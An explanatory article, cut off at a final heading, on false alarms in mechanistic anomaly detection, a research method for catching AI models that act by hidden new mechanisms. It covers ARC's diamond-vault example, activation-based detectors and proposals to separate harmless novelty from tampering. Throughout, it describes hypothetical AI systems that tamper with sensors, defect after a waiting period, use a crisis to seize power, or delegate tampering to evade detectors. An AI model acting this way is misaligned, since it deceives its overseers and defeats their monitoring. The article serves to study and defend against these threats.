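# False Positives from Harmless Novelty in Mechanistic Anomaly Detection

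## Mechanistic anomaly detection and its false alarms

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) is a research problem in AI safety. Given a neural network and a set of examples on which it behaves normally, the goal is to flag any later output that the network produces by an internal process not seen on those examples. Paul Christiano set out the problem in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical work on AI safety. MAD grew out of an older problem called "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), which is how to extract what a model has inferred about the world when its output may be misleading.

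Mechanistic anomaly detection is appealing partly because it doesn't require anyone to describe the bad behaviour in advance or to understand the network in human terms. But many harmless cases are also unlike the trusted examples, and a detector that flags them raises false alarms.

### The diamond in the vault

Christiano's running example is a vault with a diamond in it, some cameras, and a machine learning model that predicts very well what the cameras will see over the next hour. The owner could use the model to vet security plans, keeping only those for which it predicts that the cameras will still show the diamond. But the model would predict this both when the diamond stays in place and when a thief takes it and tampers with the cameras so that they show the same pictures. The owner can't tell these cases apart from the pictures, but might be able to from the model's internal computation,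 because the model has to predict the same pictures in a different way in each case.

Christiano proposes identifying the "normal reason" for the prediction and then checking whether that reason still applies in each new case. In ordinary footage, the diamond looks steady because the cameras pick up light reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the image stays just as steady, but the normal reason no longer applies. The arrangement of atoms has changed completely, and the image is steady only because the robber copied the diamond well. A method that could detect this change in the reason would catch the swap even if nobody had thought of fakes beforehand.

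Mark Xu, who works on the problem at ARC, told Filan (2023) that the diamond always represents a human who is happy, healthy and alive. The cameras then represent whatever instruments people would use to check on that person.

### The parts of the task

A mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) task has a model, a trusted set and a stream of untrusted inputs. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses a version in which a defender receives a finished network without knowing how it was trained or on what data. The defender also has the trusted set, which contains examples on which the model behaves normally. This requires more than correct answers, because the defender must also trust the mechanisms that produced them.

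The untrusted inputs are not labelled as normal or anomalous. If they were, the task would be ordinary supervised learning, as Jenner and colleagues (2024) point out in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*. Online detectors judge each input as it arrives, with only the trusted data for reference. Offline detectors can also use the whole unlabelled test batch. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, treat the online setting as harder and higher-stakes because the detector has to catch bad behaviour the first time it happens.

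Christiano formalizes the problem by treating the model, together with some property of its output such as "the diamond looks safe", as a function $f$ that gives a number for each input. On the trusted set $D$, that number varies around its average, $\mathbb{E}[f]$. For a new input $x^*$, the goal is to determine how much of the deviation $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ comes from the reasons that explain the variation on $D$ and how much comes from new ones.

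Mechanistic anomaly detection depends on a notion of a model's "reasons" that has no accepted definition in the field. Jenner and colleagues consider finding one arguably the biggest part of the problem. Experimenters therefore work with models with a deliberately planted second mechanism. A backdoor is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. A quirky model is a language model fine-tuned to answer correctly for one kind of named character and by a faulty rule for another.

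### Why an odd input is not enough

Ordinary anomaly detection is much older than MAD. Xu illustrates it with a factory that measures its widgets and holds back any that lie more than a few standard deviations from the average. The factory doesn't need a theory of bad widgets as long as it knows that the average one is good. MAD applies the same logic to a system's reasoning instead of its output, because in the cases that worry ARC the output looks normal. For example, if a system has hacked every camera and heartbeat sensor, none of their readings will look unusual.

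A model can process an innocent-looking input in a strange way, and, in Christiano's words, "a model might behave normally even on outliers". The second possibility matters most for false alarms because it implies that a detector should not flag an unfamiliar input if the model processes it in the usual way.

Westover's *MAD Agenda*, a research note on the mathematics of mechanistic anomaly detection, observes that many inputs in deployment will differ somewhat from those in training, so a method that treats a large amount of behaviour as suspicious does not solve the problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) similarly argues that many users would prefer a model that can handle noisy images, or images from a different hospital, to a system that only reports them as different.

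### Two harmless cases and a harmful one

A network that learned to add during training might later receive numbers larger than any in its training data. If it adds them with the same algorithm, Xu would not want an alarm. These are harmless new inputs, meaning that they differ from the trusted inputs but the network handles them with its usual mechanism.

Filan gives a stranger counterexample, in which the AI guarding the diamond has only ever built walls against robbers. One day the devil appears and says the diamond is safe only if the AI beats him at chess. The AI plays and wins. Xu granted that this is probably a different mechanism from wall-building, yet the diamond is still in the vault. The mechanism is new but harmless, because an internal process absent from the trusted set has led to a good result.

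Hacked cameras are the harmful new mechanism, the thing the detector exists to catch.

Harmless new mechanisms can arise in ordinary text. Christiano lists some everyday pairs of cases on which researchers could test a detector, including one in which a character in a story screams. In the trusted stories, the model writes the scream because it represents the character as scared, while in the new story it does so because it represents the character as excited. A detector passes this test by flagging the new scream as anomalous, even though the sentence is harmless.

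It is therefore useful to distinguish the two kinds of benign novelty. Flagging the large sums is an error by the standards of the task, and a better detector would avoid it. The chess game does meet the definition of an anomaly, so a detector is right to flag it, even though whoever receives the alarm finds nothing wrong. Detecting mechanisms more accurately would not help that person and could make things worse because, as Christiano noticed, it may make a clever new defence look as suspicious as tampering.

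The boundary between a new input and a new mechanism is blurry in places. Xu describes a model that checks the date. The check gives the same result throughout training and a different result some time afterward. ARC would like to flag such changes, since a treacherous model could use a date check to behave well for 49 days and misbehave on the fiftieth. But a harmless model whose training data has no dates from 2024 will also trigger the alarm on January 1, 2024. Whether that is a new input or a new mechanism depends on how finely one divides mechanisms, which has not been defined.

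Xu also distinguishes two settings by whether the untrusted inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted set. If they do, and the trusted set has a million examples, the detector can flag everything it has not seen before, and the false alarm rate will still be around one in a million. Anything harmless that happens much more often than that would probably have appeared in the trusted set already, and collecting more data lowers the rate further. If deployment brings inputs of a kind the trusted set never covered, the size of the trusted set no longer limits the false alarms.

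### Scores, thresholds and what they hide

Existing detectors are far cruder than a search for reasons. Most use the model's activations, the numbers its internal layers compute between input and output. Typically, as in Johnston and colleagues' work, researchers run the trusted examples through the model, record the activations at each layer, and fit a simple statistical description to them. Each new input then gets an anomaly score, which increases as its activations depart from that description.

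The detector flags any input that scores above a chosen threshold, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. Keenan and colleagues suggest, as one option, setting the threshold so that this rate is, for example, 5% on the trusted set. That means 50,000 false alarms per million harmless inputs, even when none of them are novel. The 5% rate holds only for inputs like the trusted ones, and the rate on new kinds of harmless input could have any value.

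Papers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a random anomalous input scores higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, report AUROC to avoid this choice. They warn in a footnote that choosing a threshold in practice may be difficult when the trusted examples are all easy questions and harmless hard questions should also count as normal.

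AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If trusted questions score between 0 and 3, harmless hard questions between 5 and 6, and anomalous hard questions between 7 and 8, the AUROC on the hard questions is 1. But a threshold fitted to the trusted set would be below 3 and would flag every harmless hard question. A high AUROC therefore shows that a good threshold exists, but doesn't show whether anyone could find it from trusted data alone.

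### How a narrow trusted set makes harmless inputs look worse

The most common score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the trusted average relative to how much the trusted data vary in each direction:

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations for the new input, or of features computed from them, and $\mu$ is the average of the same list over the trusted set. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each value varies across the trusted set and how the values vary together. If the list contains only one number, the formula gives its distance from the mean in standard deviations, much as in the widget factory.

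Because the distance uses $\Sigma^{-1}$, the inverse of that table, it gives less weight to directions in which the trusted data vary a lot. *Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments* (2024), which applies the distance to industrial monitoring, presents this as one reason the distance is useful, and I agree for machines whose normal state is well sampled. The distance also gives a lot of weight to directions in which the trusted data hardly vary, whatever the reason for the low variation.

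A made-up case with two directions shows what can go wrong. Say that one direction in a model's activations tracks how difficult a question is, and another tracks whether some trigger is present. The two are uncorrelated, so the distance becomes

$$d = \sqrt{\left(\frac{\text{shift along difficulty}}{\text{spread along difficulty}}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\text{shift along trigger}}{\text{spread along trigger}}\right)^2}$$

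The trusted questions are all easy, so their spread (standard deviation) is only 0.5 along the difficulty direction, compared with 1 along the trigger direction. A hard but harmless question that is shifted 2 units along difficulty, and in no other direction, scores 2 / 0.5 = 4. An anomalous question that is shifted 3 units along the trigger direction scores 3 / 1 = 3. The harmless question therefore gets the higher score despite its smaller shift.

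No threshold flags the anomalous question without also flagging the harmless one. If the trusted data follow a bell curve in both directions, a 5% false positive rate on the trusted set puts the threshold at about 2.45, and the detector flags both questions. At a threshold of 3.5, the detector flags only the harmless question, even though its performance on the trusted set looks excellent, with about 2 false alarms per 1,000. A broader trusted set would help. If it had included enough hard questions to raise the spread along difficulty to 2, with the average unchanged, the harmless question would have scored 1 and the anomalous one still 3.

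Experimenters deliberately make the trusted questions easy and the test questions hard. The *mad research update* from the research group EleutherAI describes training a detector only on easy examples and testing it on hard ones to see how the shift affects the detector's performance.

Real activations have many directions, and none is labeled, for example, as "difficulty". Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, studied the Mahalanobis distance in image classifiers and observed that a few directions explain almost all the variation in the training data. They hypothesized that much of the useful signal for spotting anomalies is in the remaining directions, which matter little for the classification itself. If this carries over to MAD, a detector would owe its sensitivity to directions along which trusted data barely vary. A harmless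 input that shifted along one of them could then score very high, even though the shift barely affected how the model reached its answer.

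## The view that examples of normal behaviour cannot separate new good actions from bad ones

Even a detector that could read a model's reasons directly, instead of relying on crude distances between activations, would have to allow some unfamiliar reasons and block others. It would have to do this using only examples in which nothing unfamiliar happened. Some researchers doubt that such examples are enough to tell which reasons to allow. The doubt goes back to Christiano's 2022 post for the Alignment Research Center, whose appendix gives a fairly precise rule for detecting anomalies and explains where the rule goes wrong.

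### A rule for unfamiliar reasons

The post's appendix drops the main text's simplification that "the normal reason" is a single story. A large network is probably a mess of separate heuristics, and perhaps a thousand of them contribute to the prediction that the diamond will look steady. Some of these contributions may be bad. Even if nobody tampered with a camera in any trusted example, there may have been a small chance of tampering, so the best explanation of the model's behaviour would include tampering among the reasons.

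Christiano starts from an idealized case in which $N$ separate reasons can each make the diamond appear safe. Reason $k$ does so with probability $p_k$ on the trusted data, and no two reasons operate at once. Nobody knows which of them are bad. But people who prepared the trusted set carefully may be confident that the bad ones have a total probability below some small number $\varepsilon$. The rule then works as follows:

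1. Choose an $\varepsilon$ larger than the probability of tampering and other bad reasons on the trusted set.
2. Call a subset $S$ of the reasons "plausibly good" if it explains at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the behaviour on the trusted set:

$$\sum_{k \in S} p_k \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon)\,(p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_N)$$

3. Take a new input for which the model predicts a safe-looking diamond. Work out how much of that prediction each plausibly good subset explains, and keep the lowest figure.
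4. If some plausibly good subset fails to explain the prediction, flag the input.

This is worst-case reasoning. The true set of good reasons is one of the plausibly good subsets, but nobody knows which, so an input passes only if every one of those subsets explains it.

In a hypothetical vault, cameras show the diamond by daylight in 90% of the trusted cases, by lamplight in 9.95%, and by infrared during power cuts in 0.05%. The weights are therefore 0.9, 0.0995 and 0.0005. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, a subset must explain at least 0.999 of the behaviour.

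| Reasons kept | Share of trusted behaviour explained | Plausibly good? |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight, lamplight, infrared | 1.0000 | Yes |
| Daylight, lamplight | 0.9995 | Yes |
| Daylight, infrared | 0.9005 | No |
| Lamplight, infrared | 0.1000 | No |
| Any one reason alone | 0.9000 at most | No |

Daylight and lamplight pictures pass because both plausibly good subsets contain their reasons. The rule flags every infrared picture, including the harmless ones. An explanation without infrared still accounts for 0.9995 of the trusted behaviour, so judging by the weights alone, infrared could be what $\varepsilon$ was meant to exclude.

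In a trusted set of a million examples, about 500 would be infrared, so infrared would pass the simpler rule that Xu described to Filan, which flags only what the trusted set never contained. Christiano's rule is stricter because it doesn't assume that the trusted set is perfectly clean. Lowering $\varepsilon$ to 0.0004 would let infrared pass, since a subset without it would then explain too little of the trusted behaviour. But $\varepsilon$ has to stay above the true rate of tampering. If tampering might also account for 0.0005 of the trusted behaviour, no value of $\varepsilon$ lets infrared pass and still catches the tampering.

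The rule also needs a limit on how finely an explanation can be divided. Christiano wants choosing a subset to resemble picking terms from a sum, not training a classifier that can single out individual cases. If the choice were that flexible, someone could always build a subset that leaves out only the input under test. That subset would still explain the trusted set almost as well, so the rule would flag every input. In a comment on the post, Christiano listed this among the steps that could fail, saying that ARC would need to bound the number of sub-explanations to avoid false positives.

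When the reasons are separate, the false alarm rate on ordinary inputs is easy to bound. The rule flags an ordinary input only if its reason has a weight of $\varepsilon$ or less, so $N$ reasons produce false alarms on at most a fraction $N\varepsilon$ of ordinary inputs. In the vault example, this bound is 0.3% and the actual rate is 0.05%. Christiano calls these failures "quantitatively mild and extremely manageable", which would be true with a few thousand reasons and an $\varepsilon$ of one in a billion.

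In his own, less favourable example, $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion and there are a billion equally important reasons, perhaps a billion types of object permanence. If the diamond appears safe because of type 79927168, the rule can't tell that type from sensor tampering. The same is true of every other type, so the rule would flag every ordinary input. The errors are mild only if there are far fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ reasons.

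Christiano suggests making $\varepsilon$ small enough, or having the AI produce plans whose reasons follow roughly the same distribution as on the trusted set. If the distributions are similar, bad reasons should be about as rare as they were among the trusted examples.

### When the trusted set contains no thefts

A much worse kind of false alarm appears when the AI has to do something that the trusted examples never called for. Christiano lists three ways in which the diamond can appear safe:

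- **No theft:** nobody tries to steal it.
- **Clever defence:** somebody tries, and the AI stops them.
- **Tampering:** somebody makes the sensors show a safe diamond even if it has gone.

Now suppose that all the trusted examples come from quiet nights. "No theft" alone explains all the trusted behaviour, so it counts as a plausibly good subset for any $\varepsilon$. It explains nothing about a night when the AI stops a robber, or a night when a robber takes the diamond and feeds the cameras a false picture. Both nights score zero, the lowest possible value, and the rule flags both. Using these scores to separate defences from tampering would give an AUROC of 0.5.

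The remedies for the mild case don't work here. Reducing $\varepsilon$ doesn't help, because the defence has no weight on the trusted set to protect. Adding a million more quiet nights wouldn't help either. And the AI can match the trusted distribution of reasons only by giving up defence altogether.

Christiano worries that the detector "may work too well". The clever defence, like the chess game against the devil, is a harmless new mechanism, so a sharper detector would not solve the problem. Xu made the same point to Filan using the example of building a wall. An AI that has never built a wall or manipulated a sensor will trigger the alarm by doing either, so it can do little when a robber arrives.

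In Xu's standard example, a meteor is heading for Earth, and people would like their AI to do something drastic and unprecedented to deflect it. A treacherous AI might instead start a rebellion while everyone is distracted by the meteor. Both responses are new, and so is the situation that prompts them. Filan doubted that any notion of a "reasoning mechanism" would distinguish the deflection from the rebellion.

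### How typical the severe case is

Vaniver, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, argued under Christiano's post that cases like the robberies and meteors are not exceptions, and that "wanting to do things for unusual reasons" describes the typical important case. If such cases were rare, people could perhaps tolerate a detector that flagged them. The vault is a misleading example because its owner wants a situation to stay as it is, whereas someone who asks an AI for a safe cure for cancer wants something that has never happened. No trusted example can show a drug curing that cancer "for the normal reason", because no drug has done it.

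Vaniver allowed that the approach might still work despite this objection. Even when a cure is new, the answer to "is the patient healthy?" may still have something like a normal reason behind it. But this might not be true of designing a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure built around a star to capture its energy, because there is no familiar end state to check.

Christiano accepted the distinction and replied that the patient should appear on camera for the normal reason, but needn't stay healthy for the normal reason. The AI may bring about the good result in a new way, but it is suspicious if the result reaches the instruments in a new way. He suggested a possible way to tell these cases apart, but was less confident in it than in his choice of research focus. He considered eliciting latent knowledge and catching deceptive models already hard, and worth solving, without any shift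 in the kind of input. He also doubted that anyone could say much about the shifted case before solving the simpler one. If the whole approach failed, he expected it to be because nobody could define explanations or find them.

That is a reasonable order for research, but it does not answer Vaniver's claim. If the most valuable uses of AI require new mechanisms, a method that cannot handle them covers only the less valuable uses. Christiano partly answered this in the post itself. He wrote that an AI barred from using certain kinds of new mechanism could still be superhuman, and in many cases could find solutions that no human understands, as long as the diamond appeared on camera in the usual way. He added that how far this holds depends on how the model organizes its thinking.

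### Nanobots and drills

David Matolcsi, a theoretical researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, returned to the objection after leaving. He explained his doubts in a sequence of posts that began with *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), and ARC recommended the sequence to readers who want to understand objections to its research.

Matolcsi imagines a trusted set in which nanobots never appear. A robber then builds a swarm of them to steal the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots down the robber's nanobots after they have grabbed the diamond but before they have left the vault, and the diamond falls back into place. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that anyone could define the "usual" reasons for the diamond staying in the vault so that they include this battle but exclude camera tampering.

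According to Matolcsi, the rest of ARC agreed that a detector working from examples alone would raise false alarms in cases like this one. But he expected them constantly, whenever a robber brought a somewhat different type of drilling machine, while his colleagues thought that if the AI was otherwise harmless, a false alarm would take a more outlandish case.

The nanobot battle involves a harmless new mechanism, but if the AI bars the door as it always has, a new drill is just a harmless new input. So the people at ARC were partly disagreeing about whether a detector would mistake new inputs for new mechanisms.

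Matolcsi wasn't sure that the disagreement meant anything, since ARC had no working algorithm and no idea what one would look like. This weakens his own forecast as much as his colleagues'. Nobody has counted alarms on drills, because there is no working algorithm to test. Still, at least one person at ARC took the problem seriously, and in a reply to Matolcsi named false positives in mechanistic anomaly detection among the objections that "loom largest".

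Little has changed since. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview by one of ARC's researchers, lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan and says that it is mostly on hold. The overview adds that nobody has turned the hope behind it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, still believes that explanations would help define goals in terms of the causes behind what people observe. But he wrote in *Returning to ARC* that ARC had spent little time on this recently, because he expects the main bottleneck to be finding explanations at all.

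### Narrow and broad reasons

One way to avoid false alarms is to describe the usual reason for a behaviour more generally, so that more cases fit it. Xu took this approach in a discussion with Filan about an AI journalist that has never covered a coup. The AI might report one in the ordinary way, by looking at the footage, describing what it sees and sending the story to the newspaper. Xu would count that as the same mechanism applied to new material, but he would want an alarm if the AI started making things up.

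Filan then imagined the AI in Russian military command, deciding how to respond to a revolt by part of its own army. Its behaviour could be described as still applying its general principles of reasoning, but that description is so general that it would also fit an AI that had been waiting all along for a chance to take over and now saw one. Xu called the objection "extremely valid".

Matolcsi presents this view as a dilemma. A scheming model behaves well during training only because good behaviour serves its hidden goals. If "the usual reason" is defined narrowly, the detector will catch the scheming model's betrayal, but it will also flag a lot of harmless novelty. If it is defined broadly, the detector may miss the betrayal, because the model is still taking whatever action best serves its long-term power, as it always has. The model may even have committed small, invisible acts of subversion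 during training, so the betrayal would not be entirely new. Matolcsi grants that a line between betrayal and harmless novelty might exist, but says he never understood why ARC believed that it had to.

Christiano encountered a version of the broad half of this argument in 2022, when Vikrant Varma suggested in the comments that a deceptive model's scheming would already be among the causes of its good behaviour in training, so the normal explanation would include it. Christiano replied with the example of a model that decides whether to tell the truth or turn on its owners. On the trusted set it always decides to tell the truth, so an explanation that replaces the decision with the constant answer "tell the truth" still accounts for all the trusted behaviour. When the model later decides to lie and says that the diamond will stay in the vault, this explanation does not account for the output,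 and the rule flags it.

This is a good reply to Varma, and it works by choosing the narrow meaning. The rule looks for the most restrictive explanation that still fits the trusted set, so it treats anything that never varied there as a constant. This catches the schemer, but it also produces false alarms when the AI is honest. On quiet nights, the part of the model that computes whether a defence will succeed doesn't affect the prediction, so the explanation can replace its output with "no defence". On the night of the robbery, this reduced explanation predicts an empty vault while the model predicts a diamond, so the rule flags the defence. The date check that Xu worried about is another example.

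### What the argument proves

This could mean that no detector can separate good novelty from bad, or only that the trusted set doesn't contain enough information to do it. A variation on the vault example helps to decide which. Two owners have the same model and the same trusted footage of quiet nights. One wants to keep the diamond, while the other, a film studio, only needs the pictures and forbids any use of force against intruders. The first owner wants a forceful defence to pass and tampering to trigger an alarm, and the studio wants the reverse. A detector that receives only the model, the trusted set and the new input will classify each input the same way for both owners, so it must be wrong for one of them.

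A detector cannot separate new good actions from bad ones if the trusted set is its only information about what the owner cares about. This limit doesn't apply to a detector with another source of that information, and the critics haven't shown that every such source must fail.

An obvious way to help separate new good actions from bad ones is to improve the trusted set. If 2% of the trusted cases are thefts that the AI stopped, then "clever defence" has a weight of 0.02, which is too much to drop when $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, so defences pass. But this assumes that the explanation treats all defences as one reason. If it splits them evenly among 40 types of drill, each type has a weight of 0.0005 and the rule flags them all. A forty-first type would have no weight. The data can't settle whether to count one reason or 40, and the disagreement over drilling machines depends on this choice.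 Adding stopped thefts to the trusted set helps to the extent that the model's internal processes group them together.

A slow, trusted model would also settle what counts as an anomaly. According to Matolcsi, ARC often studied a simpler problem in which a fast, untrusted model learns to do the same tasks as a slow, trusted one. An anomaly is then anything the fast model does that the slow one wouldn't have done. Sending up nanobots, for example, isn't an anomaly if the slow model would have done it too. Matolcsi agrees that this removes the philosophical confusion, but he doubts that it makes detection any easier. He compares a strong chess network with a search through every line of play, which would take far too long to run. The two often choose the same move, but he can't imagine matching the network's activations to parts of the search.

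The opposite doubt is that detectors may be unable to tell mechanisms apart at all. Christiano's best hard case, in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, is the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test $n$, one picks a random whole number $a$ below $n$ and checks whether $a^n$ leaves the remainder $a$ when divided by $n$. Primes pass for every $a$, but so do the Carmichael numbers, such as $561 = 3 \times 11 \times 17$, which aren't prime. Better tests distinguish primes from Carmichael numbers, but people knew the Fermat test for many years before they found one. Christiano gave about a 20% probability that some precise version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

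Even a proof of that claim wouldn't reduce the false alarms in the vault. To let the clever defence pass, a detector needs some reason to treat one distinguishable new action differently from another.

Christiano looks for a basis for this distinction in the chain of causes that leads to a sensor reading. A defence changes an early link, why the diamond is still in the vault, while tampering changes a later one, why the camera shows it. In the 2022 appendix, he concedes that the problem doesn't seem fixable with only one sensor, because "the normal reason for the sensor to fire" covers the whole chain and doesn't mark the point at which the diamond is safe. He hopes that a second sensor would mark that point as the place where the causes of the two readings meet.

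## The view that tampering leaves inconsistencies that good actions do not

Christiano's second sensor is a pressure plate under the diamond. On a quiet night, the camera and the plate both give good readings because the diamond is in place. The same is true when the AI has just fought off a robber in a way nobody has seen before. A robber who wants to hide a theft has to tamper with each sensor separately, by feeding the camera a false picture and putting a matching weight on the plate.

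ARC has tried to use this difference to let harmless new mechanisms pass while still flagging tampering.

### Where the causes meet

In his 2022 post for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano proposes that the detector examine why the two readings agree, as well as why each one is good. In both the "no theft" and "clever defence" cases, the readings agree because the diamond is safe, while tampering makes them agree in a way that doesn't depend on the diamond's safety.

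The post includes a toy version set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. A glider is a small pattern that moves diagonally across the grid, one cell every four steps. One sensor sits at position (25, 25) and another at (75, 75). In the trusted cases, whenever the second sensor fires exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider has crossed both. Two separate gliders with the right timing could produce the same readings. An agent that clears debris and then sends a glider across has done something new, but the sensor readings still agree because of a single glider. The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* describes the goal of turning an explanation of this pattern into a detector that separates real gliders from coincidences and other mechanisms.

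For the vault, Christiano's rule keeps the tolerance $\varepsilon$ from his earlier proposal but applies it to the agreement between the sensors:

1. Explain why the camera and the plate agree on the trusted set.
2. Consider every sub-explanation, meaning a selection of the explanation's causal links, that still accounts for at least $1-\varepsilon$ of that agreement.
3. For the new input, keep only the sub-explanations that also explain the good camera reading and the good plate reading, each taken separately.
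4. Among those, find the one that explains the least of the agreement on the new input. If it explains too little, flag the input.

The third step is the new constraint. To see what it does, suppose that the diamond is in the vault on 90% of trusted nights and at a jeweller's on the rest. Each sensor gives 1 if it shows the diamond and 0 if it doesn't. The covariance of two readings measures how strongly they vary together. Honest sensors both match the diamond's presence, so their covariance is the variance of that presence:

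$$\text{Cov}(\text{camera}, \text{plate}) = 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$$

If a robber tampers on one trusted night in 100,000, the covariance changes by less than one part in 10,000. So with $\varepsilon = 0.001$, a sub-explanation can leave out tampering as a source of agreement, but it must include the diamond.

| Causal link | Kept? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place → each good reading | Yes | The trusted readings depend on it |
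| Variation in the diamond's presence → agreement | Yes | It produces nearly all the trusted agreement |
| Clever defence → diamond in place | Yes, on a night with a defence | Neither reading has an explanation without it |
| Tampering → each good reading | Yes, on a night with tampering | Neither reading has an explanation without it |
| Variation in tampering → agreement | No | It produces almost none of the trusted agreement |

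On the night of a defence, the sub-explanation has to include the defence to explain why the camera shows a diamond. The defence acts through the diamond, and the trusted data require the link from the diamond to the agreement between the readings, so that agreement is explained and the input passes. On the night of a theft, the sub-explanation covers each faked reading but not their agreement, so the rule flags the input.

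Without the third step, the rule could drop the link from the defence to the diamond, because it wasn't needed on any trusted night. The defence would then look as suspicious as the tampering.

Tampering gives the readings a common cause, the robber. The rule catches this because the readings' agreement in the trusted set can be explained without a robber. But if both readings pass through one computer, their agreement in the trusted set also depends on that computer, and a robber who altered its records might escape detection.

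The choice of sensors also gives the detector some of the information about the owner's aims that the trusted footage lacks. An owner who wants to keep the diamond picks sensors whose readings have the diamond as their common cause. A film studio that only needs the pictures could attach two recorders to one camera, so that the common cause is the image. A faked image would then pass, as the studio wants.

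The covariance version also requires some variation across trusted nights in whether the diamond is in the vault, though none of it has to come from thefts. If the diamond stays in the vault on every trusted night, both readings are constant and their covariance is zero, so the second step has no agreement to explain.

Christiano wrote that the proposal's success depends on the details of how explanations work, and he mostly set the proposal aside until ARC had those details. He thought it could plausibly work with cumulant propagation, which estimates a network's behaviour by carrying statistics such as means and covariances from one layer to the next. He also suggested testing it in a small simulated world with a robot, some pushable rocks, two cameras and a diamond on a pressure plate. After 200 steps, a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the edge. A good detector would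 pass plans that trap the robber and flag plans that put diamond-coloured objects in front of the cameras. Christiano expected even toy problems like this to be hard to solve with mechanistic anomaly detection.

### Removing part of the plan

A later ARC proposal avoids comparison with trusted examples. Matolcsi, who described it in his 2025 critique, thinks the common-cause proposal was its precursor. The later proposal relies on the inconsistencies that tampering can leave when the AI carries out only part of its plan. For example, one camera may show a diamond while the other shows an empty vault. A partly completed defence may fail to save the diamond, but the cameras will still agree on whether it is there.

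The proposal assumes a powerful model that can predict what the cameras would show after any subset of the AI's planned actions. If the predicted footage from different cameras conflicts for any subset, the detector flags the plan as tampering.

Suppose a robber will succeed unless the AI both bars the door and calls the guards. An honest AI plans to do both, while a dishonest AI lets the robber in and plans to fake the pictures from both cameras.

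| Actions kept | Honest plan: bar the door, call the guards | Tampering plan: fake camera 1, fake camera 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Both cameras show an empty vault | Both cameras show an empty vault |
| First only | Both cameras show an empty vault | Camera 1 shows the diamond, camera 2 an empty vault |
| Second only | Both cameras show an empty vault | Camera 1 shows an empty vault, camera 2 the diamond |
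| Both | Both cameras show the diamond | Both cameras show the diamond |

The honest plan passes even if no trusted example includes a barred door or a guard. Matolcsi's nanobot battle should pass too, because the cameras would agree about the diamond even if the AI sent only half its swarm. This test handles harmless new mechanisms much better than asking whether the diamond is safe for the usual reason.

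One objection is that there are too many subsets to check, since a plan with $n$ actions has $2^n$ of them, which is more than a billion for 30 actions. Matolcsi mentions this problem but expects that an efficient search would probably solve it. That seems right in simple cases. If each fake picture takes several actions and fails if any one is missing, removing a single action spoils one picture and leaves the other intact, so 30 predictions would be enough for 30 actions. A tamperer with backup methods would be harder to catch, because the detector would have to remove several actions together.

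A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows how to remove an action from a plan that humans can't read. If the AI wrote its plans in English, anyone could delete half the sentences and see what the model predicted. ARC's proposal has to work even when the plan is in an internal code with no obvious boundaries between actions. Matolcsi thinks that crude deletions, or noise added to the model's activations, might still reveal some tampering, and he supports such experiments. But he doesn't see what ARC's work on explanations adds to them, and he knew of no concrete proposal at ARC for using that work here.

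The AI could also delegate the tampering. Suppose its only action is to hire a crew that fakes both cameras. Without that action, both cameras show an empty vault, and with it, both show a diamond, so no subset of the plan makes them disagree. As Matolcsi understood it, ARC hoped to solve this problem by removing parts of the explanation for why the plan works. Removing "the crew fakes camera 1" would make the cameras disagree again.

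But the explanation for an honest defence also includes facts such as that gravity is constant. Matolcsi did not know whether removing that fact would make the predicted pictures contradict each other. If it did, the detector would flag the honest defence.

In *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, his 2022 post for ARC, Christiano was less worried about delegation. He argued that people could closely supervise an AI's actions for signs that it was creating or recruiting other agents, and that it would be a mistake to give up on an approach too early because of such cases. This may catch tampering, but the supervisor would still have to distinguish an AI that hires tamperers from one that hires extra guards.

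### When the robber attacks the cameras

The fragility proposal can raise a false alarm when a robber does the tampering. Suppose a robber intends to steal the diamond and fake the pictures from both cameras. The AI plans three actions: guard the diamond, protect camera 1 and protect camera 2. The full plan works, and both cameras correctly show the diamond.

The detector then tries only the part of the plan that protects camera 1. The robber takes the diamond, so camera 1 correctly shows an empty vault while camera 2 shows the robber's fake picture. The two pictures contradict each other, and the detector flags an AI that has done nothing wrong. The same thing happens if the detector tries only the part that protects camera 2. The other six subsets of the plan give consistent pictures.

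The detector could avoid both contradictions by never removing the action that guards the diamond. But it would then have to recognize which actions really protect the diamond, which is much of the original problem. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution. He considered it fairly serious, though less serious than the lack of any way to implement the proposal.

This false alarm doesn't depend on novelty. The test doesn't use the trusted set, so adding thousands of foiled attacks on cameras to that set would not prevent the false alarm. The common-cause rule seems to handle the case better, at least in theory. The rule depends on how the full plan works, and under that plan both readings still come from the diamond. But applying it requires an explanation of the model's behaviour, which nobody can yet produce for a large trained network.

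### A slow model as the standard

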